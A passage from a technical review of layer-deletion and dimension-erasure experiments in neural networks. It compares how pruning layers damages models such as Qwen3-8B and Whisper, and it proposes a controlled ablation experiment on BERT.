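*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) tested models that predict values in tables of data, and read out an intermediate prediction after every layer. Skipping an early layer generally caused a drop in performance that later layers did not reverse, though one small model did recover. Performance also fell when the researchers skipped a middle or later layer, but it recovered over the following layers, which the paper interprets as self-repair by layers with overlapping functions. Some models were also sensitive to losing their last layers when predicting numbers, possibly because they had to choose among up to 5,000 numerical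 ranges.

### Deleting several layers

When Veit and colleagues deleted growing numbers of random blocks from residual networks, the error rate rose smoothly. They took this as evidence that residual networks behave like ensembles, which are groups of models whose predictions are combined, because an ensemble's performance also declines smoothly as it loses members. But accuracy could also decline smoothly without an ensemble if each block contributed a small amount to the margin. Labels with small margins would then flip after a few deletions, and labels with large margins after many.

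The damage from deleting several layers of a language model depends strongly on the choice of layers. Garcia deleted layers from Qwen3-8B using two selection methods. One selected layers that could be moved within the network with little effect on the output, and the other selected layers with similar representations.

| Layers deleted from Qwen3-8B | Rise in perplexity, chosen by swapping positions | Rise in perplexity, chosen by similar representations |
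|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 9.6% |
| 3 | 10.2% | 24.3% |

Three carefully chosen deletions did about as much damage as one poorly chosen deletion. With both methods, the damage increased fairly gradually from one deletion to three. These figures can't be used to test whether the effects are additive, because Garcia's comparison does not include separate effects for all three deleted layers.

*Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) also found that the effect of deleting layers depends on which ones are deleted. The researchers removed 8 of a model's 32 layers. Perplexity was 14.6 when they chose layers that neither amplify nor dampen small disturbances, and 23.8 when they used a common measure of how little each layer changes the representation. Deleting layers from the end gave 25.4. The first two methods had no layer in common, and combining them gave a slightly better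 perplexity of 14.2. In Mistral, another language model, the most dispensable layers were deep in the network, so a choice that works for one model may not work for another.

Damage can also rise suddenly as more layers are deleted. *Six Layers Less* (2026) deleted layers from the encoder of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, in order from least to most harmful when deleted alone. The word error rate, averaged over four languages, rose modestly and roughly linearly up to six deletions, then jumped at the seventh. The error rate also varied widely among 50 random sets of six layers, so the damage depends on which layers are deleted as well as how many.

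The jump might reflect an interaction between layers, such as the loss of the last layer able to replace the others. Or the seventh layer might have mattered much more on its own than the sixth. Whisper's text generation could amplify either effect, because each word depends partly on the words already generated, so one mistake can lead to more. Comparing the joint damage with the sum of the damage from erasing each layer alone would help separate these explanations.

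*Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (2026) attributes pruned models' sudden failures on multiple-choice questions to the disruption of an internal transition, presumably the depth at which one answer starts to stand out from the others. If so, the effect of pruning can depend on which layers are removed as well as how many. The paper covers only tasks with a fixed set of answers and leaves open whether free text generation has a comparable transition.

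Some of the difference between smooth and sudden damage may come from how researchers average their results. The label for a single input flips at one deletion, but averaging over inputs that flip at different points produces a smooth curve. Averaging over random sets of layers smooths it further, because a network might collapse after five deletions in one order and after fifteen in another. Veit and colleagues deleted random blocks, while the Whisper curve follows one fixed order, so a sudden collapse was easier to see in Whisper.

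The spacing of the deleted layers matters too. *Six Layers Less* suggests that one large gap may do less damage than several smaller ones. This agrees with *Accordion*, in which neighbouring layers did less joint damage, relative to the sum of their individual effects, than spaced ones.

### Varying the number of dimensions and layers

None of the experiments described here varies the number of erased dimensions and the number of layers independently, over a wide range, in the same classifier. The experiments on BERT's outliers come close, but they cover only a few dimensions and erase the same ones in every layer. In each of five small transformers, Khemais erased the most important part of the first layer, then both important parts of that layer, then also the important parts of deeper layers. Because the last step adds parts and layers at the same time, their effects can't be separated.

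A direct test would keep the total number of erased dimensions fixed and vary how they are spread across layers. In BERT-base, it could erase twelve dimensions in one layer, four in each of three layers, or one in each of twelve. A larger experiment might combine 1, 4, 16 or 64 dimensions per layer with 1, 3, 6 or 12 layers. Testing 100 random sets for each of the 16 combinations would take 1,600 passes through the test data, which is feasible for a model of that size.

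Erasing only random sets of dimensions would probably make the classifier look too robust, as it did in AlexNet. The experimenter should therefore also erase the dimensions with the largest single effects and use a greedy search to find backups in later layers. Erasing the same coordinate at every depth should be tested separately from erasing different coordinates at different depths, because the two-layer identity predicts that erasing one coordinate repeatedly will often remove the same signal twice.

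Erasing a dimension in an early layer may change the average values of dimensions in later layers, so a replacement mean measured in the intact network may no longer be typical. Measuring the means layer by layer, with the earlier erasures in place, would avoid this. Concept scrubbing fits its erasers in the same way.

For each combination of erasures, the experimenter should record the margin and the share of labels that flip, then compare the fall in the margin with the sum of the falls from single erasures. The experimenter could also repeat some runs while holding the layers between two erasures at their original outputs. This would show how much of any difference comes from the first erasure's effect on those layers.
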